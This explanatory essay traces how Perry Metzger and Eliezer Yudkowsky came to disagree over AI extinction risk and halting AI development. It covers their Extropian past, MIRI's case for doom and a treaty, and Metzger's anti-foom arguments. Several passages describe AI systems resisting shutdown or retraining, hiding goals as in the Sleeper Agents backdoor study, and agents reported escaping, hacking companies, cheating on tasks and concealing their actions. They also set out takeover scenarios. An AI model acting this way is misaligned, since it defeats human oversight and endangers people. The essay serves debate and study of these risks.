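# Perry Metzger and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI Doom and Pausing AI

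## Who Metzger and Yudkowsky are and the mailing list they shared

Perry Metzger and Eliezer Yudkowsky are American writers on technology who disagree about whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity and whether governments should stop people from building it. Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and self-taught, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He believes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at every kind of mental work, would kill everyone, and he said so in TIME magazine in 2023. Metzger works in computer security and runs the Cryptography mailing list. According to CryptoCoinsNews, he describes himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist", meaning that he wants technology to remake human beings and markets to replace the state. He chairs Alliance for the Future,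 a Washington nonprofit that opposes restrictions on AI development.

In their argument, "doom" means the extinction of humanity by AI, not a lesser harm. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and Yudkowsky expects doom because he expects alignment to fail. A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable AI. Yudkowsky wants a halt, which is an internationally enforced stop with no fixed end. Open-weight models complicate both proposals because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

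Both men spent part of the 1990s among the Extropians, a mostly libertarian movement that wanted to extend human life and ability through technology.

### The Extropians and their politics

The movement grew up around a magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988, and an organisation, the Extropy Institute. It aimed to overcome the biological, psychological and cultural limits on human life, which in practice meant life extension, drugs to sharpen the mind, AI, space settlement, and nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. A reporter for The Observer (1995) visited a gathering in a crowded apartment in Culver City, California, where the guests were programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. The institute's president, the philosopher Max More, wrote in a leaflet for members, *Extropy Institute information* (1997), that its most popular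 service was an e-mail list, founded in 1991. The list was large for its day. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney among the notable members.

More's leaflet partly explains why people with these hopes distrusted governments. It lists "centralized, coercive governance" alongside the inevitability of death among the dogmas that Extropians challenged. The magazine discussed how free markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government, and how "spontaneous order" could help people handle accelerating change. Spontaneous order is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that good arrangements can arise from many separate choices without a planner. If change keeps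 speeding up, planners have less and less time to understand it, which makes central control look worse. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) named as influences both Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, whose philosophy, Objectivism, holds that each person's own life and interests come first.

The extropians also had plainer grievances against the state, which taxed them and restricted the drugs and encryption they wanted. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an observer of the movement, described people who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Extropy Institute's later *Support our future*, publicity for an online conference, included a similar but milder declaration that nobody should have "absolute power" to hinder scientific and medical advances. An international halt on AI would require something close to that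 power over one branch of research.

### What Metzger did there

Metzger started the mailing list. The best evidence is *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, a short message in which More (2001) says so and points to the 1991 entry in the institute's history. More was answering a subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, who had been surprised to learn it. In *Diminishing degrees of separation*, Fehlinger (2001) explained that friends had told him about Metzger as a man who seriously intended to live forever, and that he had then searched the archive and found signs that Metzger had founded the list. More wrote ten years after the event, but he ran the institute and had no obvious reason to credit someone who had left.

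The founding messages are not public. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reports that an archive on GitHub covers 1996 to 2003 and that the official archive begins in October 2003. Fehlinger had heard, but wasn't sure, that early members were promised anonymity outside the list. So there is little public record of the years when Metzger was, in More's phrase, "incredibly prolific."

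One early statement by Metzger on the Singularity does survive, from a neighbouring list, the Cypherpunks, whose members wanted strong encryption to protect people from governments. When a subscriber asked in July 1994 what the word meant, Metzger (1994) replied in *Re: Singularity... what is it?* that the rate of progress is increasing, and that the increase is itself increasing, so at some point in the next century more will change in an hour than in all of history so far. He wrote that the world would then become incomprehensible "TO US", though he presumed that the people alive at the time would not really notice.

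This differs from the account that made the term popular. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named a specific cause, which was that technology would create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Metzger's reply doesn't mention such entities. It describes a curve that gets steeper. An ordinary exponential curve can do that forever without a break at any point, which is perhaps why he thought that people living on it would feel nothing odd. His reply was only a few lines to a newcomer, so it is limited evidence of his views. In this debate, "Singularity" covers both the hoped-for or feared point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable and the more general sense of progress moving beyond what people can foresee.

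Metzger had quit the list before its public archive begins. He came back in March 1997 to explain why, writing in *Is "Extropian Greed" an oxymoron?* that he had been spending his time talking about getting rich and very little of it getting rich. He thought too many Extropians praised capitalism while short of money, or took life-extension pills of slight benefit while eating a high-fat diet. A few days later, in a reply to Hanson (April 1997), he complained of too much "wouldn't it be neat if" and too little "how to".

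Metzger's own programme was modest and personal. In *Practical Extropianism*, Metzger (1997) recommended diet, exercise and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He also gave money to libertarian causes, because he thought a couple of hours' earnings sent to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, did more good than tens of hours of amateur politics. In a message of 30 May 1997, he wrote that a massive breakthrough in nanotechnology the following week would change his means but not his priorities. In the same message he called himself an Objectivist, though not a strict one, and said he might some day find a way to save the world, but that doing so would be worthwhile only if he needed it saved or could make a profit from it. In July, in *what to change?*, he saw little point in keeping a human body once technology could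 replace it.

Two messages from that September are more relevant to his later arguments. On the Extropians list, Metzger (1997), in *Extropian views*, wrote that he had no obligations to other people except those he had freely accepted, though he often helped them because he liked to. On a cryptography list, in a post headed *Privacy Extremists* that he labelled a flame, he dismissed the appeals to child molesters, terrorists and drug dealers that people used to justify limits on privacy. Someone who has spent years treating public danger as the standard pretext for control will be slow to accept a new danger as grounds for a new control, but this has no bearing on whether he is right about AI.

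### Yudkowsky before the change

On 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then 17, wrote to someone whose praise of nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine had set off a discussion on the Extropians mailing list. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that he subscribed to the list, that none of the Extropians had got round to making contact because actually doing something was foreign to them, and that nanotechnology mattered less than technologies for raising intelligence. Four months later, Metzger made nearly the same complaint about the Extropians, but he wanted them to look after their money and their arteries, while Yudkowsky wanted to bring on the Singularity.

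Two days after that letter, he was drafting a campaign to spread the idea to a majority of the human race as soon as possible. Parts of his outline survive in a reply by Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996). Its first argument was that computers double in power every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the designers experience them. This matters if the designers are themselves programs. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of design work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so in theory an infinite series of doublings fits into four calendar years.

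The second argument was recursive intelligence amplification, in which a mind that improves its own intelligence becomes better at improving it further. People now call the result an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving its successors. Sullivan doubted that the doubling trend had predictive power. He also pointed out that list members disagreed about whether any amplification had happened yet, let alone whether it would be recursive, which was a fair objection in 1996. He suspected that the strong version of the Singularity was more cultish than Extropianism in general.

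On 30 August 1999 another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, described the Singularity as a sea of turmoil that humans might not survive crossing. Yudkowsky (1999), whose email signature at the time read "Voting for Libertarians", answered "Untrue" in *Re: Singularity?* and described how it might happen. His scenario required a planetary computer network, some open-source code for a seed AI (a program able to improve itself), and a laboratory belonging to the nanotechnology company Zyvex, left connected to the internet behind what humans call "security". The AI would improve itself, get into the laboratory and use it to build whatever it needed, and everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic". He added that this was at least the idea.

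Yudkowsky meant to be reassuring when he described a machine breaking into a laboratory and remaking the world without asking anyone. The scenario is reassuring only if the machine would do the right thing, which he was inclined to believe. He had argued on the list that goals converge at high enough levels of intelligence, much as accurate pictures of the truth do. In September 1999, in *PHIL: The One Adaptation*, he wrote that evolution, though indifferent to truth and morality, had produced human minds that could grow to mirror the universe's logic, and might even serve its ultimate purposes, if it has any. If evolution could get that far, a far better mind should get further. On this view, the dangerous part of the transition is the period when frightened humans can still interfere, and moving faster shortens it.

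### How speed became the danger

Yudkowsky's change of mind came in at least two steps. In September 1999 he asked the list how such institutes got started, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, and by March 2001 he was signing his messages as a research fellow of an institute he had co-founded. That year he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document that treats it as an open question whether a transhuman mind would be helpful or hostile. He now thought engineers had to build benevolence in, and the document sets out design features meant to do that.

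In 2001 Yudkowsky noticed the problem but did not yet conclude that anybody should stop. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he harshly criticises his younger self for not saying "Stop". He blames the loss of status, his reluctance to slow a Singularity that seemed right and necessary, and above all the embarrassment of not being able to say that he was ready to start coding. He dates his full realisation to late 2002, when he saw that a person can follow the best available argument, make no mistake that anyone could have caught, and still die as a result.

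That makes the speed of the 1999 scenario look quite different, because if everything is over before anyone has time to panic, nobody has time to notice a wrong goal and correct it either. By 2008, Yudkowsky was writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that a single misstep could be fatal, that testing could not guarantee that an AI had taken on the intended values, and that no English sentence such as "make people happy" could specify them. He was no less confident about speed. That same year he defended the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion against Hanson, who doubted it, in exchanges that MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

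The 2008 essay is a recollection written to teach a lesson. The 1999 messages and the 2001 document support its general outline, but only his word supports the reasons he gives for not stopping.

Yudkowsky's politics changed more slowly. In January 2002, in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, he was still defending the Extropians against the sociologist James Hughes, who had written that they dismissed catastrophic risks. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticised Yudkowsky's institute for ignoring the part politics must play in making AI safe. An e-mail from Yudkowsky (2003) reproduces the passage Hibbard objected to, in which Yudkowsky expected little good from any AI rules Congress would end up adopting. Hibbard counted the institute among those who would allow AI without regulation. For some time, then, Yudkowsky believed that a mistake with AI could kill everyone and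 that legislators were the wrong people to prevent it.

### The exchange of January 2004

Yudkowsky was on the Extropians list by November 1996, and Metzger was posting there again from the end of March to the middle of September 1997, so they overlapped for at least five months. No exchange between them on that list has been found. On 4 January 2004 they argued about whether evolution would continue among superintelligences on SL4, a list Yudkowsky had set up for people who already took the Singularity seriously.

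Metzger argued that trying to get rid of natural selection is like trying to get rid of gravitation. He said there will be selection pressure whenever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that this left out most of the conditions. Selection also needs frequent death to free up resources, substantial variation in heritable traits, substantial differences in reproductive success, a correlation between the traits and that success, and many generations. He added that selection uses up the variation it depends on, and that intelligence improves designs vastly faster.

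Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, addressed the conditions one at a time. He argued that many single-celled organisms evolve despite having no appreciable limit on their lifespan. Variation arises over time, and different experiences may be enough to produce it. Slight advantages compound, and breeders have changed animals greatly in six to twelve generations, as Russian domestication experiments showed. Companies, societies and investment strategies evolve without genes. The discussion was already heated, and he asked why the idea provoked such a "vitriolic reaction".

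The compound-interest point is sound, but the effect is slower than it looks. A lineage that multiplies 1 per cent faster than its rival in each generation outnumbers it by less than three to one after a hundred generations, and by about 21,000 to one after a thousand. Slight advantages therefore need many generations, which was one of Yudkowsky's conditions. The Russian breeders got quick results because they let only a small, tame fraction of each generation reproduce, which met his condition of a substantial difference in reproductive success. But Yudkowsky's list does not show that the conditions would fail among superintelligences. If many superintelligences were copying themselves quickly and were short of resources, they could well meet most of the conditions.

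Metzger also conceded part of the point. He expected future entities to design their descendants and intelligence to guide much of the change, with competition tempering the result. He and Yudkowsky are therefore closer on evolution than their tone suggests, but they still disagree about how many superintelligences there will be. If one system improves itself as fast as Yudkowsky imagined in 1999, it will have no rivals for selection to act on. Competition will never stop if many parties advance together along the steepening curve of progress in Metzger's 1994 definition.

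Neither man raised regulation or the fate of ordinary humans in this exchange. Metzger did write that death would stay frequent, "especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". Judging by his 1997 remarks about keeping a human body, he did not expect to be among the less prepared.

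## Yudkowsky's case for halting AI development

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open the possibility of a safe superintelligence. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The warning in its central sentence, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, applies to any group that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The case for a halt therefore depends on what is wrong with those techniques and why nobody could fix them in time.

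Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, first published on the website of their company Mechanize, that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to respond to. The closest thing to one is MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. It gives the institute's position, which Yudkowsky shares. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky reviewed it and is one of its listed authors.

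### From human-level AI to the wrong goals

The essay starts from the claim that AI ability will not stop at the human level. Evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed, but connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI is also software that other software can revise, which makes an intelligence explosion possible. The best historical example is the board game Go. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

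The essay goes further and asserts that AI "vastly outstrips" people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Readers on LessWrong answered with counterexamples. Go programs could play reasonably well by 2009 but needed about eight more years to far surpass humans, and chess programs took about forty. A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole. The more modest claim, that human ability is no natural stopping point, now has more support. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that solved a well-known mathematical problem that people had failed to solve.

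MIRI next argues that very capable systems will pursue goals, in a thin sense. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, but it keeps choosing moves that lead towards a win and changes its plans whenever the opponent blocks them. An AI needs the same persistence to finish long and difficult work, and companies are trying to build it in because customers will pay for it. But a person who tries to switch the system off or retrain it is also an obstacle to its goal. The system can resist without a survival instinct, because it is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running.

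Much better evidence for this part of the argument appeared in 2026. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in a September review that carries the book's title (So8res is Soares's screen name), report that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that about 700 agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and that many tried to hide what they had done. So agents now work around people and rules that get in their way. However, nobody knows of any lasting harm, and cheating on a task is much less serious than seizing the planet.

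The danger depends on developers being unable to choose the AI's goal, a problem MIRI splits in two. Outer alignment means picking a goal that is safe for a very capable system to pursue, which was Yudkowsky's main worry in 2008. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all, which MIRI now considers the more fundamental difficulty. Engineers build a modern AI by writing a procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs score well, not by writing its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good outputs during training.

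MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured one simple thing, passing on genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that tracked good nutrition until junk food appeared. Yudkowsky took comfort from evolution in 1999 but now draws the opposite lesson from it. The analogy shows that a precise training target need not become the trained system's goal, but not how far the goals of modern AI systems will differ from their targets, because developers, unlike evolution, can examine a half-trained system, change the data and start again. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but replies that if developers reject systems whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may only teach the next ones to hide such reasoning.

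Some experimental evidence supports that worry. The essay cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic, in which a model given secret instructions in training kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. But the researchers had planted the secret themselves, so the experiment helps show whether tests would reveal a hidden goal, not how often one would arise. The most important training method, in which people rate the model's outputs, fails once the raters can't follow the work. OpenAI said so in July 2023 when it set up a team to align superintelligence, and it disbanded the team ten months later.

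### Why the first failure would be the last

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity even if it hated no one, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it. Its reasons are that people use air, water, sunlight and food that could serve other ends, and that they might build a rival superintelligence. MIRI adds that even if people posed no threat, factories that multiplied fast enough could overheat the Earth within months.

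Some economists' reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything still gains from trading with a weaker one, because each can specialize in what it gives up the least to produce. MIRI answers that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from force. Once people had cars, for example, they turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

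As for the means, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal people. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking. MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific *progress*, which is too strong, since it admits a few lines later that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. It answers that fast thinkers would plan carefully and test little, as designers of space probes do, and would favour very small machines or engineered microbes because experiments on these run quickly.

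The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts the book's illustrative story, in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that humanity will turn to it for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one of many possibilities. In an interview that Gioino reports, Soares compared the situation to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, in which he would be sure of losing without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. That is a fair answer to people who demand the exact method, but confidence in Carlsen comes from thousands of recorded games, and no such record exists for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence.

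People usually make unreliable technology reliable by letting it fail and fixing it. MIRI says that this stops working when the first failure could kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems would not solve the problem, because a system that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can. Similarly, someone's good behavior in a board game, when they know others are watching, is little evidence of how they would use real power.

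Other researchers who worry about AI most often disagree with MIRI on this point. If systems roughly as good as human experts exist for several years before anything far better does, developers could study how they go wrong and set them to work on alignment. One commenter on the essay put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent and thought a three-year window made it look about three times less likely. A reply compared this to raising a dragon in a city, where whatever people learn from the baby dragon has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. The reply is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the last step, but it could make that step much smaller. The two sides disagree about how much smaller.

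Yudkowsky has recently attributed the difficulty as much to people as to machines. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, who had previously worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records that they took turns stating beliefs and raised a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled high disagreement. They then argued at length about scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. MIRI similarly predicts that even a well-funded crash programme would fail, because its leaders would have to pick out the few sound proposals from many put forward by people with strong incentives to oversell their own.

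### How much of the argument has to hold

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That conclusion doesn't depend on the virus, which is only an illustration, or on an intelligence explosion, since AI could still surpass human ability more slowly. But it fails if AI stays near the human level, if capable systems lack persistent goals, if training gives them the right goals, if a hostile system lacks the means to win, or if people can correct their first serious mistake.

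If the five claims were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 per cent. For an overall chance of 90 per cent, each claim would need about 98 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities gives too low an answer because the claims aren't independent, since a system capable enough to defeat humanity would probably also be good at hiding its goals. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could try many routes to takeover and would need only one to work. This strengthens the claim about means but not the claim about training. The argument is least secure on whether training will instil the wrong goals and whether anyone could notice and correct them in time.

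MIRI sometimes puts it less strongly. In a May 2026 post, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods. The case for a halt doesn't require a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, since many people would stop a project that had a one in three chance of killing them.

### The TIME article and the airstrike

Yudkowsky took this case to the general public only after he had more or less given up on solving the technical problem in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked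 for too little and responded in TIME on 29 March with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down".

In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a 2026 episode of his podcast, Shapira reads out the notorious passage from Yudkowsky's article. In it, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large training runs and the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap over the years, make no exceptions for governments or armed forces, track every GPU sold, and immediately sign agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". Elsewhere in the article, he ranked preventing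 extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of one, but he did not propose that anybody use nuclear weapons.

The investor Marc Andreessen and others said this was a call for violence. Yudkowsky had distinguished violence by individuals from force by states some weeks earlier. On 10 February 2023 he wrote that alignment theorists never advocate violence, then explained that he meant individuals initiating force. He did not object to police or, in principle, to military action against laboratories that work on superpathogens, and he said he would wholeheartedly back a treaty banning large training runs. After the article appeared, he argued that a state prepared to bomb a Russian data center would be much safer if it announced in advance exactly what would provoke an attack. The threat is meant to ensure that nobody builds the data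 center.

The argument resumed in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Shapira condemned the attack but defended the TIME passage, arguing that every strictly enforced treaty ultimately relies on force. His guest, the engineer John Alioto, objected that the passage makes no exception for allies or for countries that never signed, and that data centers have people in them. Alioto is right about the wording. The passage refers to a country *outside* the agreement, and a country can't break a treaty it hasn't joined, so bombing it would be better described as a preventive attack than as enforcement. Soares is blunter. Gioino quotes him comparing the policy to American strikes on Iranian enrichment sites, and saying he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centers if they had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.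 Still, both men are talking about what governments should do, not inviting private citizens to attack anyone.

### The treaty, and why a short pause would not do

The proposal has become more detailed since 2023, though its core is the same. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it. It does not think the United States and a few allies could do this alone. As a first step, it asks for an "off switch", the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects on command. Governments would identify everyone involved, track the hardware, and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored, secured sites. They would also decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how it would proceed. MIRI hopes governments not yet ready for a ban will want the switch anyway, because it would help with smaller accidents, such as a flood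 of misinformation from bots during an epidemic.

To enforce the ban, Yudkowsky and Soares want nuclear powers to declare that they will watch AI research closely and strike any country that pursues it, according to *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of their book in The Spectator. The reviewer thought this had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, and asked sarcastically whether China would mind if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement in 2025. MIRI says its sample treaty shows that a global halt is possible, and that a halt was the only scenario its researchers examined that did not carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A memo on MIRI's blog, updated in October 2026, collects Chinese statements since 2017 that show a willingness to engage on AI governance, which falls short of a willingness to halt development.

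If MIRI is right that alignment could take several generations of researchers, a six-month pause would not help much. Companies would resume afterward with the same methods and no better understanding. They also could not safely continue until just before the point of no return, because nobody knows where it is. Even a permanent cap on computing power would weaken over time. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a developer could do within the cap what had once taken 32 times as much computing power. This is why the TIME article called for lowering the cap over time.

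Some people accept much of the argument but want less than a halt. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) there was a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling it. Yet he asked only that AI companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He hopes that AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned systems to align their successors. The ban it proposes would last at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, and it sets no date for that.

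## Metzger's case against doom and against a halt

Metzger agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will far surpass human beings, but he expects this to take years or decades and doubts that any system could reach godlike intelligence within hours of its creation. His most detailed argument is a thread he posted on X on 25 April 2023, about four weeks after Yudkowsky's article in TIME. His views on regulation appear mostly in short pieces he signed as chairman of Alliance for the Future. The Alliance has also published unsigned documents that go further, but these show the organisation's position, and he may not agree with every detail.

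### A slow climb to superintelligence

The thread is about "foom", slang for an intelligence explosion that takes only hours or days. Metzger (2023) wrote that "Eliezer and his acolytes" believe foom is inevitable and will come without warning. He then considered the first AI able to engineer its own improvements. He guessed that a human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, so even a very efficient AI would need many trillions. He concluded that such an AI would already be running on some of the best hardware available, such as the wafer-sized chips from the company Cerebras, and would be little smarter or faster than a person.

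He considered how such a system might speed itself up. It could buy more hardware, but everyone was already buying all they could. Cerebras machines took months to arrive, cost millions of dollars and drew 20 kilowatts each, so a big order would also need a new data center. With an unlimited budget, the AI might have a few thousand copies of itself running after many months. It could design better chips, but a manufacturer such as TSMC would need many months to make them, and he expected them to be a few times better at most. Tens of thousands of people were already looking for better algorithms and had made no instant breakthroughs.

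Metzger still considers nanotechnology a real prospect, as he did in the 1990s, but he thought even a large team of AIs might take years to develop it. The work needs vacuum chambers, which are slow to build and pump out, and every test takes time. He added that if a less scrupulous AI seized hardware that was reading MRI scans or doing other paid work, people would notice, and the AI would still need something useful to do with the machines. It might learn from cults how to control large numbers of people, but that would also be slow.

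By his own figures, buying the machines would be even harder than he suggested. A few thousand machines at millions of dollars each would cost several billion dollars, while he spoke of "hundreds of millions of dollars or more". Three thousand machines would draw 60 megawatts.

The argument is weaker on the hardware used for training, which he deliberately set aside. Metzger noted that training usually takes far more computing power than running the finished model, but whoever trains the first such system can then use all that computing power to run copies. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion words in 100 days. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per word as running the model, so in principle the same chips could produce 30 trillion words in the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million words a second. If a person thinks at five words a second, that is the output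 of about 700,000 people. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but even at a tenth of that rate the company would have the equivalent of 70,000 workers on the first day, without ordering any new machines.

Metzger's estimate of a few thousand copies after many months therefore looks much too low. But a godlike mind wouldn't necessarily appear the same day. If tens of thousands of people already work on algorithms, 70,000 more workers would multiply the effort a few times over, and they would have to share their chips with their own experiments. Metzger's points about factories and vacuum chambers also still hold. The calculation suggests progress much faster than he expected but slower than foom.

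The scenario Metzger attacked closely resembles the one Yudkowsky described in 1999, but MIRI's current argument for doom doesn't depend on it. Slower progress would still help, by giving people time to correct mistakes and by making it more likely that many systems advance together, as Metzger assumed in 2004. He didn't develop either point in the thread, though he did say that much of the world's AI hardware would be busy with paying work. He also didn't say that people would still be in charge at the end. He expected AIs to become "deeply, deeply, deeply superhuman" by designing better AIs, and wrote that the change would look almost instantaneous beside 200,000 years of human history. The thread is a good argument against one AI overpowering everyone in a week, but it leaves open what happens to people over the following decades.

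An aggregator reposted the thread without replies, and no answer from Yudkowsky has turned up. The two men may well have argued elsewhere on X, but their 2004 dispute on SL4 is the fullest exchange between them found so far. In 2023 Metzger wrote mockingly of a "Yuddite Orthodox FOOM Event", a pun on Yudkowsky's name and the Luddites, the nineteenth-century English workers who smashed machines.

In August 2023, Metzger discussed the subject for nearly an hour on *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2023), an episode of the podcast The Dynamist with Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at Catholic University. The Dynamist advertised the episode by asking whether "doomerism" had grown out of science fiction or whether someone was running a public relations campaign. Neither answer would settle whether AI is dangerous, since a belief people picked up from a film could still be true.

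### Experience before rules

Metzger later made the comparison with science fiction himself. In Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*, an undated op-ed probably from late 2025, he told Congress that *The Terminator* "was entertainment, not a documentary". He asked it to override state laws on AI, many of which he said were aimed at harms that had not occurred or were far-fetched. He accepted that some fears were legitimate, such as scams that use faked voices or video, but thought the states could deal with them under existing laws on consumer protection, privacy, discrimination and product safety.

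He argued mainly by analogy with electricity. In the nineteenth century, he wrote, the news was full of stories about its dangers, but nobody knew enough about safety to regulate it sensibly. If the states had imposed broad rules in the months after Edison's first practical light bulb, they could have stopped electrification before it began, and families would have gone without refrigerators and washing machines that few people could yet imagine. He wanted Congress to block the state laws temporarily so that lawmakers could see how AI affects society before legislating.

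The history of electricity fits this fairly well. Edison demonstrated his bulb in 1879, and Americans did not have a national electrical code until 1897, after learning a good deal from fires and electrocutions. Each of those accidents left nearly everyone alive to learn from it, but Yudkowsky claims that the first serious accident with a superintelligence would not. Metzger's thread offers a possible answer, because a slow climb in capability would produce many smaller failures that people could learn from. He doesn't use this answer in the op-ed, which never mentions superhuman AI, even though he expects AI to improve itself, as electricity never did, and become vastly more capable than people.

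In a letter to Senate leaders on 28 May 2025, published by Alliance for the Future (2025), Metzger asked them to keep a provision that the House had passed in a budget bill. It would have stopped new AI-specific state laws from taking effect, while leaving states free to enforce general laws. He said that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states and that Congress needed "breathing room" to write national standards. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* had called the same measure a "national pause".

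Metzger's organisation, Alliance for the Future, also wanted a pause, but on lawmaking. Both sides want time to think before somebody does something that is hard to reverse. Yudkowsky fears the creation of a superintelligence, while the Alliance fears early laws that become permanent. Its *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* warned against locking in assumptions that "may prove difficult to unwind" as the technology changes. Bad laws tend to last, but a legislature can repeal them, whereas extinction is irreversible. Metzger's position therefore requires the danger to be remote as well as uncertain. His thread supports this for a takeover in the first few weeks, but not for one that develops over twenty years.

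### Alliance for the Future

Alliance for the Future most likely went public in early 2024, though Metzger may have set it up some months before. Its manifesto, which appeared on the newsletter of its executive director, Brian Chau, called it a new organisation and mentioned recent scandals at Google over political bias in AI, which broke in February 2024. The Dynamist's description of the August 2023 episode calls Metzger the founder of the Alliance, which would mean that it already existed by then, but this is weak evidence because a podcast's publisher can update a description at any time. The Alliance is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby without the tight limits that apply to charities.

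Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page lists Askonas and Guillaume Verdon as the other board members. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and runs the hardware company Extropic. Metzger runs an AI startup that has not announced its product. Verdon and Metzger both know the technology and stand to gain from light regulation. Chau spoke for the Alliance about California's AI safety bill in a 2024 episode of the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Dynamist*, but the Alliance now lists him as a former executive director, without saying when or why he left the role.

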